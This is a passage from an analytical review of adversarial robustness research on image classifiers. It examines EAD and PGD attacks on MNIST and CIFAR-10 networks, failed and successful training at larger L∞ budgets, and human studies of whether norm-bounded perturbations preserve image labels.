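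EAD's design also hurts its ranking on AttackBench, which ranks by L1 distance alone. EAD penalises squared change as well, and its elastic-net rule selects almost entirely on the squared part. Cinà and colleagues observed that nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient, so step length does not depend on the gradient's size. EAD uses the raw gradient, so how far a pixel moves depends on c and on the scale of the network's logits. The top-ranked attack on ImageNet, from *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021), adapts its steps as it runs and projects exactly onto the set of images that satisfy both the L1 budget and the [0,1] range. Earlier L1 versions of PGD ignored the range when choosing their steps.

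EAD's L1 distances are therefore upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that would work. They seem fairly tight for undefended networks and for ImageNet. On some defended CIFAR-10 models they are loose, so anyone who measured those models with EAD alone would overestimate their resistance to sparse changes.

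## The MNIST test that called the infinity norm into question

In June 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues invited other researchers to fool an MNIST network they had adversarially trained (*mnist challenge*, 2017). They published the training code and the architecture but kept the weights secret, so entrants had to build their examples on other networks and hope they would also fool this one. Each entry was an altered copy of all 10,000 test digits, and no pixel could change by more than 0.3. When this stage closed in October, the strongest entry had reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. The group then released the weights so that attackers could compute gradients directly. Its own first entry, 100 steps of PGD with 50 random restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. By the time the challenge stopped taking entries in 2022, the best attack had reduced it only to 88.00%.

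Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the same network without the 0.3 limit. They called the limit unrealistic and argued that it weakened any attack that minimises something other than the peak change. They reported that EAD could fool the network with changes that far exceeded the limit but left the images looking much the same.

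"Breaking" was a contentious word for this experiment. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide that Mądry co-wrote, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) cite it as an example of stepping outside the conditions a defence was built for. They consider such work useful because it can reveal that a defence has limited value in practice, but they do not count it as a break, since the defence's creators never claimed it would withstand those changes. Sharma and Chen's conference workshop version has "Attacking" in its title instead.

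### Transfer to the defended network

Sharma and Chen drew 1,000 random digits from the MNIST test set. They altered each one until it fooled either one undefended network or three at once, then counted how many of the altered images also fooled the defended network. They expected an image that fools several networks to be more likely to fool another, and their main results come from attacks on three networks. Targeted attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, while untargeted attacks could produce any wrong label.

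The test compared four attacks. EAD and the C&W attack searched for small perturbations as in the original EAD experiments. PGD took 40 steps of ε/20 from a random starting point, and the iterative fast gradient method took 40 steps of ε/40 from the original image.

To tune PGD and the iterative method, Sharma and Chen tried every ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the highest success rate. In the targeted runs, this was 0.6 for PGD and 1.0 for the iterative method. In the untargeted runs, success stopped rising at 0.8 and 0.9 respectively, so they used those values. For EAD, they tried β at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and κ (the margin by which the wrong label's logit must exceed all others) at 10, 30, 50 and 70.

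They chose β = 0.01, the largest value they tried, and reported that it gave the highest success rates. Their detailed results support this mainly at low κ. At κ = 10, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased untargeted success from 5.7% to 39.9%. At κ = 50, all three values of β gave success rates of about 99%, and in the targeted runs the smallest β did very slightly better than the largest.

The table shows the results with three source networks. The distances are averages over the images that fooled the defended network.

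| Attack | Untargeted success | L1 / L2 / L∞ | Targeted success | L1 / L2 / L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 / 13.27 / 0.8 | 68.5% | 188.3 / 8.947 / 0.6 |
| Iterative fast gradient | 99.8% | 199.4 / 10.66 / 0.9 | 75.1% | 144.5 / 7.406 / 0.915 |
| C&W, κ = 10 | 4.9% | 23.23 / 1.702 / 0.424 | 1.1% | 34.15 / 2.482 / 0.548 |
| C&W, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.04 / 3.698 / 0.756 | 69.4% | 68.14 / 4.864 / 0.871 |
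| C&W, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.65 / 5.598 / 0.937 | 92.9% | 117.45 / 8.041 / 0.987 |
| C&W, κ = 70 | 99.0% | 119.4 / 8.097 / 0.990 | 34.8% | 169.7 / 10.88 / 0.994 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.19 / 2.636 / 0.800 | 27.4% | 25.79 / 3.209 / 0.876 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.28 / 4.192 / 0.971 | 85.8% | 49.64 / 5.179 / 0.995 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.68 / 5.839 / 0.999 | 98.5% | 93.46 / 7.711 / 1 |
| EAD, κ = 70 | 99.8% | 90.84 / 7.719 / 1 | 67.2% | 148.9 / 10.36 / 1 |

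EAD transferred more often than the C&W attack at every κ. In the targeted runs, its best transfer rate was also well above those of the two L∞ attacks, PGD and the iterative method. In the untargeted runs, those two attacks did as well as EAD, but their L1 distance was several times as large.

For comparison with these distances, MNIST pixels have an average brightness of about 0.13, so the 784 pixels of a typical digit add up to about 102. EAD's untargeted changes add up to about a fifth of that total at κ = 10 and more than half at κ = 50. PGD's add up to over two and a half times as much.

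The attacks never used the defended network's gradients, so none of these distances is the smallest that would fool it. An attacker with the weights could probably fool it with a smaller perturbation.

### From the pictures to the conclusion

Sharma and Chen argue that L∞ is inadequate as the only measure of visual distortion, because EAD's images look little changed despite their large L∞ distance from the originals.

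The table supports the first premise. In EAD's untargeted images, the largest change to any pixel averages 0.8 at κ = 10, well over twice the challenge limit. At κ = 50 the average is 0.999, so nearly every image has at least one pixel that changed from black to white or the reverse.

The evidence for the second premise is a few pictures. One figure shows a handwritten 1 after PGD attacks at ten budgets. Sharma and Chen find the noise obvious even at 0.3, where the image still does not fool the defended network. At higher budgets, they think the 1 seems to turn into a 3, though they say the distortion makes it hard to tell. The main figure compares EAD images made at κ = 10 with PGD images at ε = 0.8, because both have a peak change of about 0.8. Sharma and Chen judge the EAD images much less distorted. They did not compute SSIM or any other perceptual measure, or ask viewers to compare the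 images.

Besides showing pictures, Sharma and Chen argue that PGD's much larger L1 and L2 distances indicate "greater visual distortion". This assumes that L1 and L2 track what people see, but whether a norm does so is the question at issue. The assumption is reasonable for a gap as wide as the one between EAD and PGD, but it cannot settle closer cases. In the untargeted runs at κ = 50, EAD has the smaller L1 distance and the C&W attack has the smaller L2 distance, so which image counts as closer to the original depends on the norm used.

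Whether EAD's images look "little changed" also depends on the standard. Even at κ = 10, the average distances imply that EAD altered at least about 53 pixels, at least one of them by about 0.8. A pixel that bright would show up as a speck on a black background. A viewer comparing the altered image with the original would probably notice the difference but still read the same digit. The second premise is therefore plausible if "similar" means that people read the same digit in both images, but doubtful if it means that they can't tell the images apart.

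Changing one pixel by 0.8 and changing every pixel by 0.8 give the same L∞ distance, though nobody would think the results equally distorted. This shows, without any attack, that L∞ is a poor measure of visual distortion. The experiment also shows that images outside the 0.3 limit, some of them still easy to read, can fool a network trained to resist changes inside it. In the terms that Sharif and colleagues later used, this is evidence that staying within the limit is not *necessary* for similarity. The only evidence on whether it is *sufficient* is the remark about visible noise at 0.3, which concerns a single digit.

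### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

The main figure exaggerates EAD's advantage because it compares attacks with matched peak change but different success rates. At κ = 10, EAD fooled the defended network with 39.9% of its images, at an average L1 distance of 19.19. PGD at ε = 0.8 succeeded 99.9% of the time, at an average L1 distance of 270.5. EAD's average covers only the successful images, which probably came from the digits that were easiest to attack.

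As a fixed-budget attack, PGD also does not stop once the image fools a network. According to the caption of the figure with the ten budgets, the attack on the handwritten 1 failed up to 0.3, which suggests that 0.4 was enough for that digit. A PGD image at 0.8 therefore shows the effect of a large budget, possibly far larger than the attack needed. A better comparison would have used the ε at which PGD also succeeded about 40% of the time.

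Some comparisons in the table are fairer. In the targeted runs, PGD succeeded 68.5% of the time and the C&W attack at κ = 30 succeeded 69.4%. The C&W images had an average L1 distance of 68.14, against 188.3 for PGD, and an average L2 distance of 4.864, against 8.947. The C&W attack has no L1 penalty, so the elastic net cannot explain this difference.

In the untargeted results at about 99% success, the C&W attack achieves about nine tenths of the reduction in L1 distance from PGD to EAD without using an L1 penalty. The C&W attack at κ = 50 has an L1 distance of 78.65, which is 192 lower than PGD's 270.5. EAD at κ = 50 lowers it by another 21, to 57.68. EAD does slightly worse than the C&W attack on L2 distance, at 5.839 against 5.598.

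Most of the gap thus arises because the C&W attack minimises distortion while PGD uses a fixed budget, though their different norms also contribute. To separate the two effects, Sharma and Chen would have needed an L∞ attack that searched for the smallest successful ε for each digit. Chen and colleagues had run such an attack on an undefended MNIST network, and its L1 distance was still about three times that of the C&W attack.

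Part of PGD's noise comes from how Sharma and Chen configured it. When they built untargeted images on a single network, they ran both L∞ attacks at ε = 0.7. PGD succeeded 99.7% of the time with an L1 distance of 237.1. The iterative method, which had no random start and took half as many steps, succeeded 99.3% of the time with an L1 distance of 160.8, about a third less. The main figure uses PGD, the noisier attack.

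The elastic net does better at somewhat lower success rates. With three source networks and κ = 30, EAD's untargeted images succeeded 94.5% of the time at an L1 distance of 34.28, while the C&W attack's succeeded 71.3% of the time at 51.04. With one source network and κ = 70, EAD succeeded 94.7% of the time at 61.69, and C&W 89.7% of the time at 82.85. EAD's L2 distance was slightly larger in both comparisons. The L1 penalty clearly helps examples transfer for a given total change. It may also make them look closer to the original, but that depends on whether people notice total change more than squared change, which the experiment did not test. The same group later used L1-based examples against a defence that tries to detect altered images (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*).

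The near-perfect untargeted success of the L∞ attacks may also mean less than it seems. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. The average L2 distance between successful adversarial images and their originals is 13.27 for PGD and 10.66 for the iterative method. An attacker allowed that much change could often replace the digit with a real example of another one, so the network has not necessarily made a mistake when it gives such an image a new label.

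### Training at 0.4

If a network trained with a limit of 0.3 is vulnerable to larger changes, an obvious remedy is to train it with a larger limit. Sharma and Chen retrained the network at every limit ε from 0.1 to 1.0 and tested each version against the same 40-step PGD attack it had trained on. At 0.3, the network scored 98.16% on clean digits and 91.14% under attack. At 0.4, both scores dropped to 11.35%. They stayed there at every larger limit except 0.7, where both were 10.28%.

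The retrained networks got these scores because they gave the same answer for every image. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones and 1,028 sevens among its 10,000 digits, so a network that always answers "1" scores 11.35%, and one that always answers "7" scores 10.28%. An attack cannot lower such a score, because the answer does not depend on the image.

Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 was the largest ε at which this network could be trained, and found this understandable because larger distortions are clearly visible. But visibility to people does not explain why training fails. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on optimisation. It proves that, for a linear classifier, setting all the weights to zero minimises the loss under attack once the budget is large enough. The classifier then gives the same answer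 for every input. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but they behaved similarly in the paper's experiments. Under a large budget, the gradients early in training were small and the weights barely moved from their starting values. In some cases, a whole layer of neurons stopped responding to any input, so the layers before it received no gradient and the layers after it gave constant outputs.

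Other researchers did train successfully at 0.4. The first result considered here came a year after Sharma and Chen's, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained two kinds of network at that limit. One used ordinary adversarial training, and the other used interval bounds. The interval method starts with the range of values each pixel could take within the limit, works out the resulting range at every layer, and trains the network to give the right answer even in the worst case at the output. During this training, ε rose slowly from zero.

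Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, first reproduced the failure. Starting from random weights, they could not get the training loss down at budgets (ε) above about 0.35, even with other architectures, optimisers and learning rates. They solved the problem either by taking a network already trained at 0.3 and training it for five more passes through the data at 0.4, or by raising ε from zero by 0.01 on each pass. Starting from an undefended network did not help.

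| Training at ε = 0.4 | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy under PGD at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Chen | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Gowal and colleagues, adversarial training | 99.30% | 94.48% |
| Gowal and colleagues, interval bounds | 98.34% | 89.66% |
| Shaeiri and colleagues, starting from a network trained at 0.3 | 98% | 90% |
| Shaeiri and colleagues, raising ε gradually | 98% | 91% |
| Liu and colleagues, fixed ε | 98.44% | 91.42% |
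| Liu and colleagues, raising ε gradually | 98.92% | 93.36% |

The PGD attacks ranged from 40 to 200 steps, so small differences between rows mean little. Some of the figures also overstate robustness. Under Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients, the accuracy of the two networks that Liu and colleagues trained fell to 80.42% and 83.22%. The interval-bound network has the firmest result, because Gowal and colleagues checked it with an exact solver. They proved that it classifies at least 85.12% of the test digits correctly under every perturbation within 0.4. They counted every digit the solver could not settle as an error, so the true share may be higher.

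The collapse at 0.4 was therefore a failure of one training procedure, and is no reason to treat 0.3 as a natural boundary for networks or people. It is less clear why some attempts at a fixed ε succeed. Liu and colleagues succeeded but found the result sensitive to the learning rate, while Shaeiri and colleagues varied the learning rate and still failed.

Training at the larger limit also helped against L2 perturbations. At an L2 budget of 5, the network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 0.4 was about 60% accurate, compared with 30% for one trained at 0.3. EAD's untargeted images at κ = 30 had an average L2 distance of 4.192, so a network trained at 0.4 might have resisted more of them.

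### Why no network can succeed at 0.5

At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every test digit into the uniform grey square that Mądry and colleagues had pointed out, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A network can give that square only one label, so however it is trained, its accuracy against the best attack cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, 11.35%. The constant answer that Sharma and Chen's networks learned was therefore the best available for budgets of 0.5 and above. Of the budgets they tried, training could have done better only at 0.4.

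Shaeiri and colleagues at first appeared to succeed at 0.5, with 80% accuracy under the attack used in training. When they took smaller steps and more of them, accuracy dropped to 30%. Replacing the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The network had learned to resist a weak attack that failed to find the grey square or anything like it. The stronger attacks made no significant difference to the accuracy of their network trained at 0.4.

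The sudden change between 0.4 and 0.5 reflects the kind of image involved. Shaeiri and colleagues analysed a simplified dataset in which every pixel has one of two values and each class has a typical pattern that its images follow imperfectly. If v is the original value of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier can undo any perturbation smaller than 0.5 by rounding:

$$\mathbb{1}[\,v + \delta_i > 0.5\,] = v \quad \text{for } v \in \{0,1\} \text{ and } |\delta_i| < 0.5 .$$

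The best robust classifier for this dataset therefore loses no accuracy below 0.5, but can do no better than chance at 0.5. Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, so rounding does not restore them perfectly, but most of their pixels are close to black or white.

### Digits and photographs

Rounding also shows why digits are a favourable test for EAD. EAD can push a few pixels all the way from black to white or back, whereas an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 cannot push a black or white pixel past the midpoint, however many pixels the attack changes. At κ = 10, EAD's average L1 distance is 19.19, so in a typical image it can have changed at most 38 of the 784 pixels by more than 0.5. Rounding would remove all the other changes. On images like these, the largest change to any pixel is a poor measure of how much of the digit has survived. For tasks with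 binary inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest looking more closely at how many inputs changed.

Photographs have no such gap between two pixel values. Much of their content is in the middle shades, which rounding would destroy. Carlini and colleagues say that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise with a peak of 0.3, but that a peak of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable. Networks show a similar difference. Shaeiri and colleagues applied their method to CIFAR-10 with a limit of 32/255, or about 0.125, and the network scored 33% on clean images and 16% under attack, where guessing would score 10%. On MNIST, the same approach gave 90% at more than three times that limit.

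The digits can therefore refute a general claim that similar images always have a small L∞ distance, since one clear exception is enough, but they don't show how common or noticeable such exceptions are in photographs. Widespread noise is easy to see on a digit's plain background, which puts PGD at a disadvantage in a visual comparison, whereas a photograph's texture can hide faint noise. The main figure also compares images with a peak change of 0.8, about 25 times the 8/255 limit that researchers use for CIFAR-10. At that limit, a PGD image looks nothing like the noisy digits in the figure.

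## Images within the limit that people read differently

Sharma and Chen's digits show that some readable images lie far outside the L∞ limit. Finding out whether images inside a limit still look like their originals requires showing them to people. Sharif and colleagues did this in 2018 in three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, with a total of 399 participants in the United States.

Images can be alike in many ways, so the researchers doubted that people's direct ratings of similarity would mean much, and compared the labels people gave instead. Each participant saw 25 images one at a time, picked one of ten categories for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw original images, a second saw adversarial images meant to look like those originals, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount but in a way meant to mislead people as well as the network. If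 separate groups label an image and its altered version differently, the two are not similar. Agreement is weaker evidence of similarity, because people can recognise a dog even in a badly degraded photograph.

### How Sharif and colleagues built the images

For the L∞ study, Sharif and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and used PGD with a limit of 0.1 to attack the network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained. After every step, they also adjusted the image to raise its SSIM with the original (for the second group) or lower it (for the third). Both sets of images stayed within the same limit but differed in how much of the original photographs' local contrast and structure they kept.

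A perturbation within a limit of 0.1 can destroy a lot of an image's structure. An edge in a photograph is a step in brightness. Raising the dark side by up to 0.1 and lowering the bright side by up to 0.1 can erase any step of up to 0.2, or 51 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Random noise of the same size would leave most such edges visible.

The L2 study used CIFAR-10 and the same network. The attack started from an image at a distance of 6 from the original, with either high or low SSIM. It then followed the gradient to fool the network, rescaling the perturbation to a length of 6 after each step.

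The L0 study used MNIST digits and did not use SSIM. The second group's digits came from an existing attack that changes a few influential pixels, and it altered 4.9% of the pixels on average. For the third group, a member of the team redrew 75 digits in a photo editor while watching the network's output, altering 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 per digit.

The table shows how often participants chose the correct label for the original image.

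| Norm and size of change | Originals | Adversarial images meant to look similar | Images built to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People misread some images within the limit under all three norms, but in different ways. Participants who saw the redrawn digits scored below the 10% expected from guessing, yet their average confidence was 4.19, so they clearly saw a different digit. In the L∞ study, average confidence fell from 4.45 on the originals to 3.04 on the misleading images. Participants had to pick a category even if they could make out nothing, so many of these photographs may have been unreadable without resembling anything else.

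The 79% accuracy was for images that Sharif and colleagues had made as similar to the originals as they could, by raising SSIM at each step. People still misread these images more often than the originals. The corresponding drop in the L2 study, from 93% to 89%, was not statistically significant.

### What the study says about each norm

A limit of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the result does not show that people misread images at 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 before. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might be sufficient for similarity, but add that they might also stop attacks from finding adversarial images. The L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench limit.

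The photographs were also only 32 by 32 pixels. Participants saw them at two and four times their original size as well as at their original size, but enlargement adds no detail. People misread 9% of the unaltered photographs, so there was little margin for added distortion.

In the table, people read the L∞ images less accurately than the L2 images. The L∞ images were no further from their originals even in L2 norm, since a perturbation with a peak of 0.1 on 3,072 coordinates has an L2 norm of at most 5.54. The difference in accuracy could mean that L∞ is a worse guide than L2, but it could also arise because the L∞ attack adjusted SSIM after every step and the L2 attack only at the start.

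These results do not support the elastic net. Sharif and colleagues did not test L1 or elastic-net limits, but their digits allow a rough check. No pixel can change by more than 1, so a redrawn digit with 35 altered pixels has an L1 distance of at most 35 and an L2 distance of at most 5.9. EAD's untargeted images at κ = 50, which fooled Mądry's MNIST network almost every time, had average L1 and L2 distances of 57.68 and 5.839. An elastic-net limit loose enough to allow those images would also allow many of the redrawn digits that people confidently misread.

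The L0 study does support a narrower claim by Sharma and Chen, that a digit stays readable after an attack on a small number of pixels. Their only evidence was example pictures. In the L0 study, participants read such digits correctly 97% of the time.

### Rotations and shifts

A limit can also exclude images that look harmless. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers by rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about a tenth of their width and height (three pixels for CIFAR-10). They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image, and counted the network as wrong if any of them fooled it. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, using the worst of ten random combinations for each image reduced accuracy to 20%.

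The rotated dog and horse in Sharif and colleagues' paper, with L∞ distances of at least 0.87, are two of these CIFAR-10 images. A single strong edge is enough to produce such a distance. When the edge moves by one pixel, a dark pixel next to it takes on the value of its bright neighbour, which brings the peak change close to 1. The black pixels that fill the empty corners of a rotated image can have the same effect. But the corners do not explain why the networks failed, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to 7% when Engstrom and colleagues first added a black border so that no part of the picture was lost.

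Adversarial training within an L∞ limit gave almost no protection. Against the full search, the CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 6% and the MNIST one scored 1.2%, well below the ordinary MNIST network's 26%. Images can look similar even when their difference exceeds the limit, and an attacker needs only a photo editor to exploit this. However, Engstrom and colleagues assumed that their images look similar and did not test this on viewers.

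An elastic-net limit would also exclude the rotated images. The squared L2 distance can't exceed the L1 distance times the peak change. Since their L2 distance is at least 15.83 and their peak change is at most 1, their L1 distance is at least 250, about thirty times EAD's average on CIFAR-10. Their peak change of 0.87 exceeds 8/255 by a similar factor.

### Digits that change their label inside the limit

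Sharif and colleagues showed that people misread some images within a limit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, later studied what robust networks do with such images. They distinguish two kinds of failure. The familiar kind occurs when a small change to an image alters the network's answer but not the right answer. The network can also fail by keeping its old answer when a small change alters the right one. They call images that cause this second failure invariance-based adversarial examples.

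The L∞ attack needs no access to any network. It starts with a test digit, say a 1, and searches the training set for digits of a chosen other class, such as 7 or 4. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes these candidates to find the one that lines up best with the original. It then moves the value of every pixel in the original towards its value in that target, by no more than ε. The L0 version copies only the clusters of pixels that matter for the new digit, and its successful images differ from the originals by 25.9 pixels on average.

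Tramèr and colleagues made 100 images with each attack. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand under each type of limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

| Images | Share whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| Unmodified digits | 0% |
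| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Some of these percentages are probably a little higher than the 70% rule would give. Jacobsen and colleagues, reporting the earlier version of the study, give 55% and 21% in their table, but in the text count 48 label changes for L0 and 14 for L∞ at 0.3. Both papers used the most common answer, with no 70% threshold, to choose which images to test on networks, and the higher figures may come from that looser rule.

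A figure of 14% is still enough to show that the standard MNIST limit, an L∞ distance of 0.3, does not ensure even that people read the same digit. These images stay within a limit that researchers still use, unlike the photographs in the L∞ study by Sharif and colleagues.

The jump between 0.3 and 0.4 for the hand-made images occurs because the old and new strokes become similar in brightness. Suppose someone fades the strokes of a white digit on black as far as the limit allows and draws new strokes as bright as it allows. At 0.3, the old strokes have a brightness of 0.7 and the new ones 0.3, so the original digit still dominates. At 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, which are close enough for a viewer to see a single figure made of both. At 0.5, the values are equal, which is how an attacker can produce the uniform grey square.

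### What the robust networks answered

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the images that people now labelled differently. The table shows how often each network gave the new label. ABS is a defence that compares the input with digits it can generate, and Binary-ABS is a variant that first rounds every pixel to black or white.

| Network | L0 images | L∞ at 0.3 | L∞ at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
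| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

On every set, the undefended network agreed with people most often. The reason is clearest in Binary-ABS, which rounds pixel values. Rounding turns an old stroke at 0.6 back to white and a new one at 0.4 back to black, so the network receives the original digit instead of the altered one that people see. Jacobsen and colleagues give an example in which a 1 and a 4 become identical after rounding. Rounding protects a network from small perturbations on MNIST, but it also removes faint strokes that people can read.

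The 0.3 column is the weakest part of this evidence. It appears to cover only 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. In the earlier paper, the undefended network got all of the L∞ images wrong too, and the comparison could not separate robust networks from ordinary ones. The 0.4 column covers 37 images and shows a clearer gap, although the adversarially trained network had not been trained for changes that large.

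A second experiment by Tramèr and colleagues gives stronger evidence of this pattern. They trained networks with the same architecture at L∞ limits from 0 to 0.4, and those trained at larger limits agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a network that keeps its answer for every image within ε of the original must be wrong about any of those images whose correct label has changed. But networks trained at limits below 0.1 also did worse than the undefended network on images well outside their own limits.

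Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against L1 perturbations, with limits of up to 15, and tested them on the L0 images. The networks trained with larger limits again agreed with people less, so replacing the peak limit with a limit on total change does not remove the problem.

The most striking case is a network whose designers had proved that at least 87% of MNIST test digits keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 images made by hand, agreement with people fell to 12%, close to chance. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the label of the unaltered digit, which is no longer correct for many images within the limit. The same doubt applies to the networks that Gowal, Shaeiri, Liu and their colleagues trained at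 0.4, because their scores partly measure insensitivity to real changes in the digit.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by rotating and shifting the digits during training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

### Could a better distance avoid the problem?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no simple distance will fix this. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different correct label:

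$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people give } x+\delta \text{ a different valid label}\}.$$

A network made robust beyond ε*(x) will misclassify that nearby image, while one made robust only up to ε*(x) may still misclassify more distant images that show the same object. Both problems can be avoided only with a distance measure that puts every image with the same label as x closer to x than every image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues call such a measure aligned and prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task.

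An aligned distance gives a perfect classifier that stores one example of each class and assigns any new image the label of its nearest example, which must be correct. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance that is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

The argument applies to the elastic-net penalty as much as to L∞, but alignment is a very strong requirement, because every photograph of a dog must be closer to a given dog photograph than any photograph of a cat is. A useful limit could meet a much weaker requirement, such as excluding every image with a new label while allowing as many harmless images as possible. The proof does not rule out that some distances do this better than others.

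The smallest harmful change also varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than other pairs, so one ε for a whole dataset will be too loose for some images and too tight for others. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each image, but note that this would require an automatic method at scale.

### Photographs at the standard budget

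All the label changes in Tramèr and colleagues' human study were on digits. For CIFAR-10, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues judge in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) that labels hold at 8/255, that some images look partly like another class at 16/255, and that many change class at 32/255. They base this on example images, not a study of viewers. They also link the risk to contrast, which is consistent with the fact that a perturbation within 8/255 can erase a brightness step of at most 16 levels, so low-contrast photographs are most at risk.

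The view that people still recognise images altered within the 8/255 limit now looks too optimistic. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that set a record on CIFAR-10 at this limit. It classified 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. Three members of the team and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, and in the rest no object was clear.

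If people would have labelled all the other test images correctly, their accuracy under attack would be about 90%. The attack did not cause all of their errors. The raters' accuracy on the 2,629 altered images was about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the clean versions, so they must have misread more than a tenth of the clean versions too. Three raters from the research team are also a weak basis for a general estimate. Even so, the study weakens the defence that Sharif and colleagues had merely chosen too large a limit, because AutoAttack misled people as well as the network at the limit in common use, though it was designed only to fool the network. Removing the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

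How much an attack affects people seems to depend heavily on which network it is computed on. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs to 119 people for 0.2 seconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, so small image size does not explain the misreadings. With an L2 budget of 30, changes computed on an ordinary network had little effect, but those computed on an adversarially trained network altered about 90% of people's answers. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

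This budget is large compared with a change of 4/255 to every coordinate, the most that RobustBench allows for ImageNet, which has an L2 norm of only about 6. Gaziv and colleagues also made images under an L∞ limit, but judged those by eye and found the effects comparable. Their study therefore shows that changes within a modest-looking limit can make people categorize large photographs differently, but it does not show this for a limit of 4/255.

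Adversarial training helps explain the results on CIFAR-10, where both Sharif and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks. Patterns that mean nothing to a viewer can fool an ordinary network. Adversarial training removes many of these weaknesses, so the attacker has to alter features that people also use. As networks become more robust, a fixed L∞ limit may therefore allow more images whose correct label is in doubt.

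Robust networks only partly match human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four robust models on generated images that pairs of models classified differently with high confidence. Sixty people labelled the images, and none of the four models agreed with them significantly more often than chance. The images did not start from photographs and had no distance limit, so the result provides little evidence about any particular ε. Given this result, though, it is risky to use a robust network instead of people to decide which altered images have kept their label.

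## When people notice a change

People can often see that a photograph has changed while still recognising everything in it. Labelling studies like that of Sharif and colleagues don't show when a change becomes visible, because participants may correctly label an image that looks plainly altered. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured that threshold directly for ten kinds of change to three photographs. They used the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change along a given direction that an observer reports seeing.

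In a survey of 32 papers on adversarial attacks, 27 measured changes with pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

### One norm, one threshold per photograph

L1, L2 and L∞ belong to one family, the p-norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

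As p grows, the largest changes count for more. In the limit only the very largest counts, which gives L∞.

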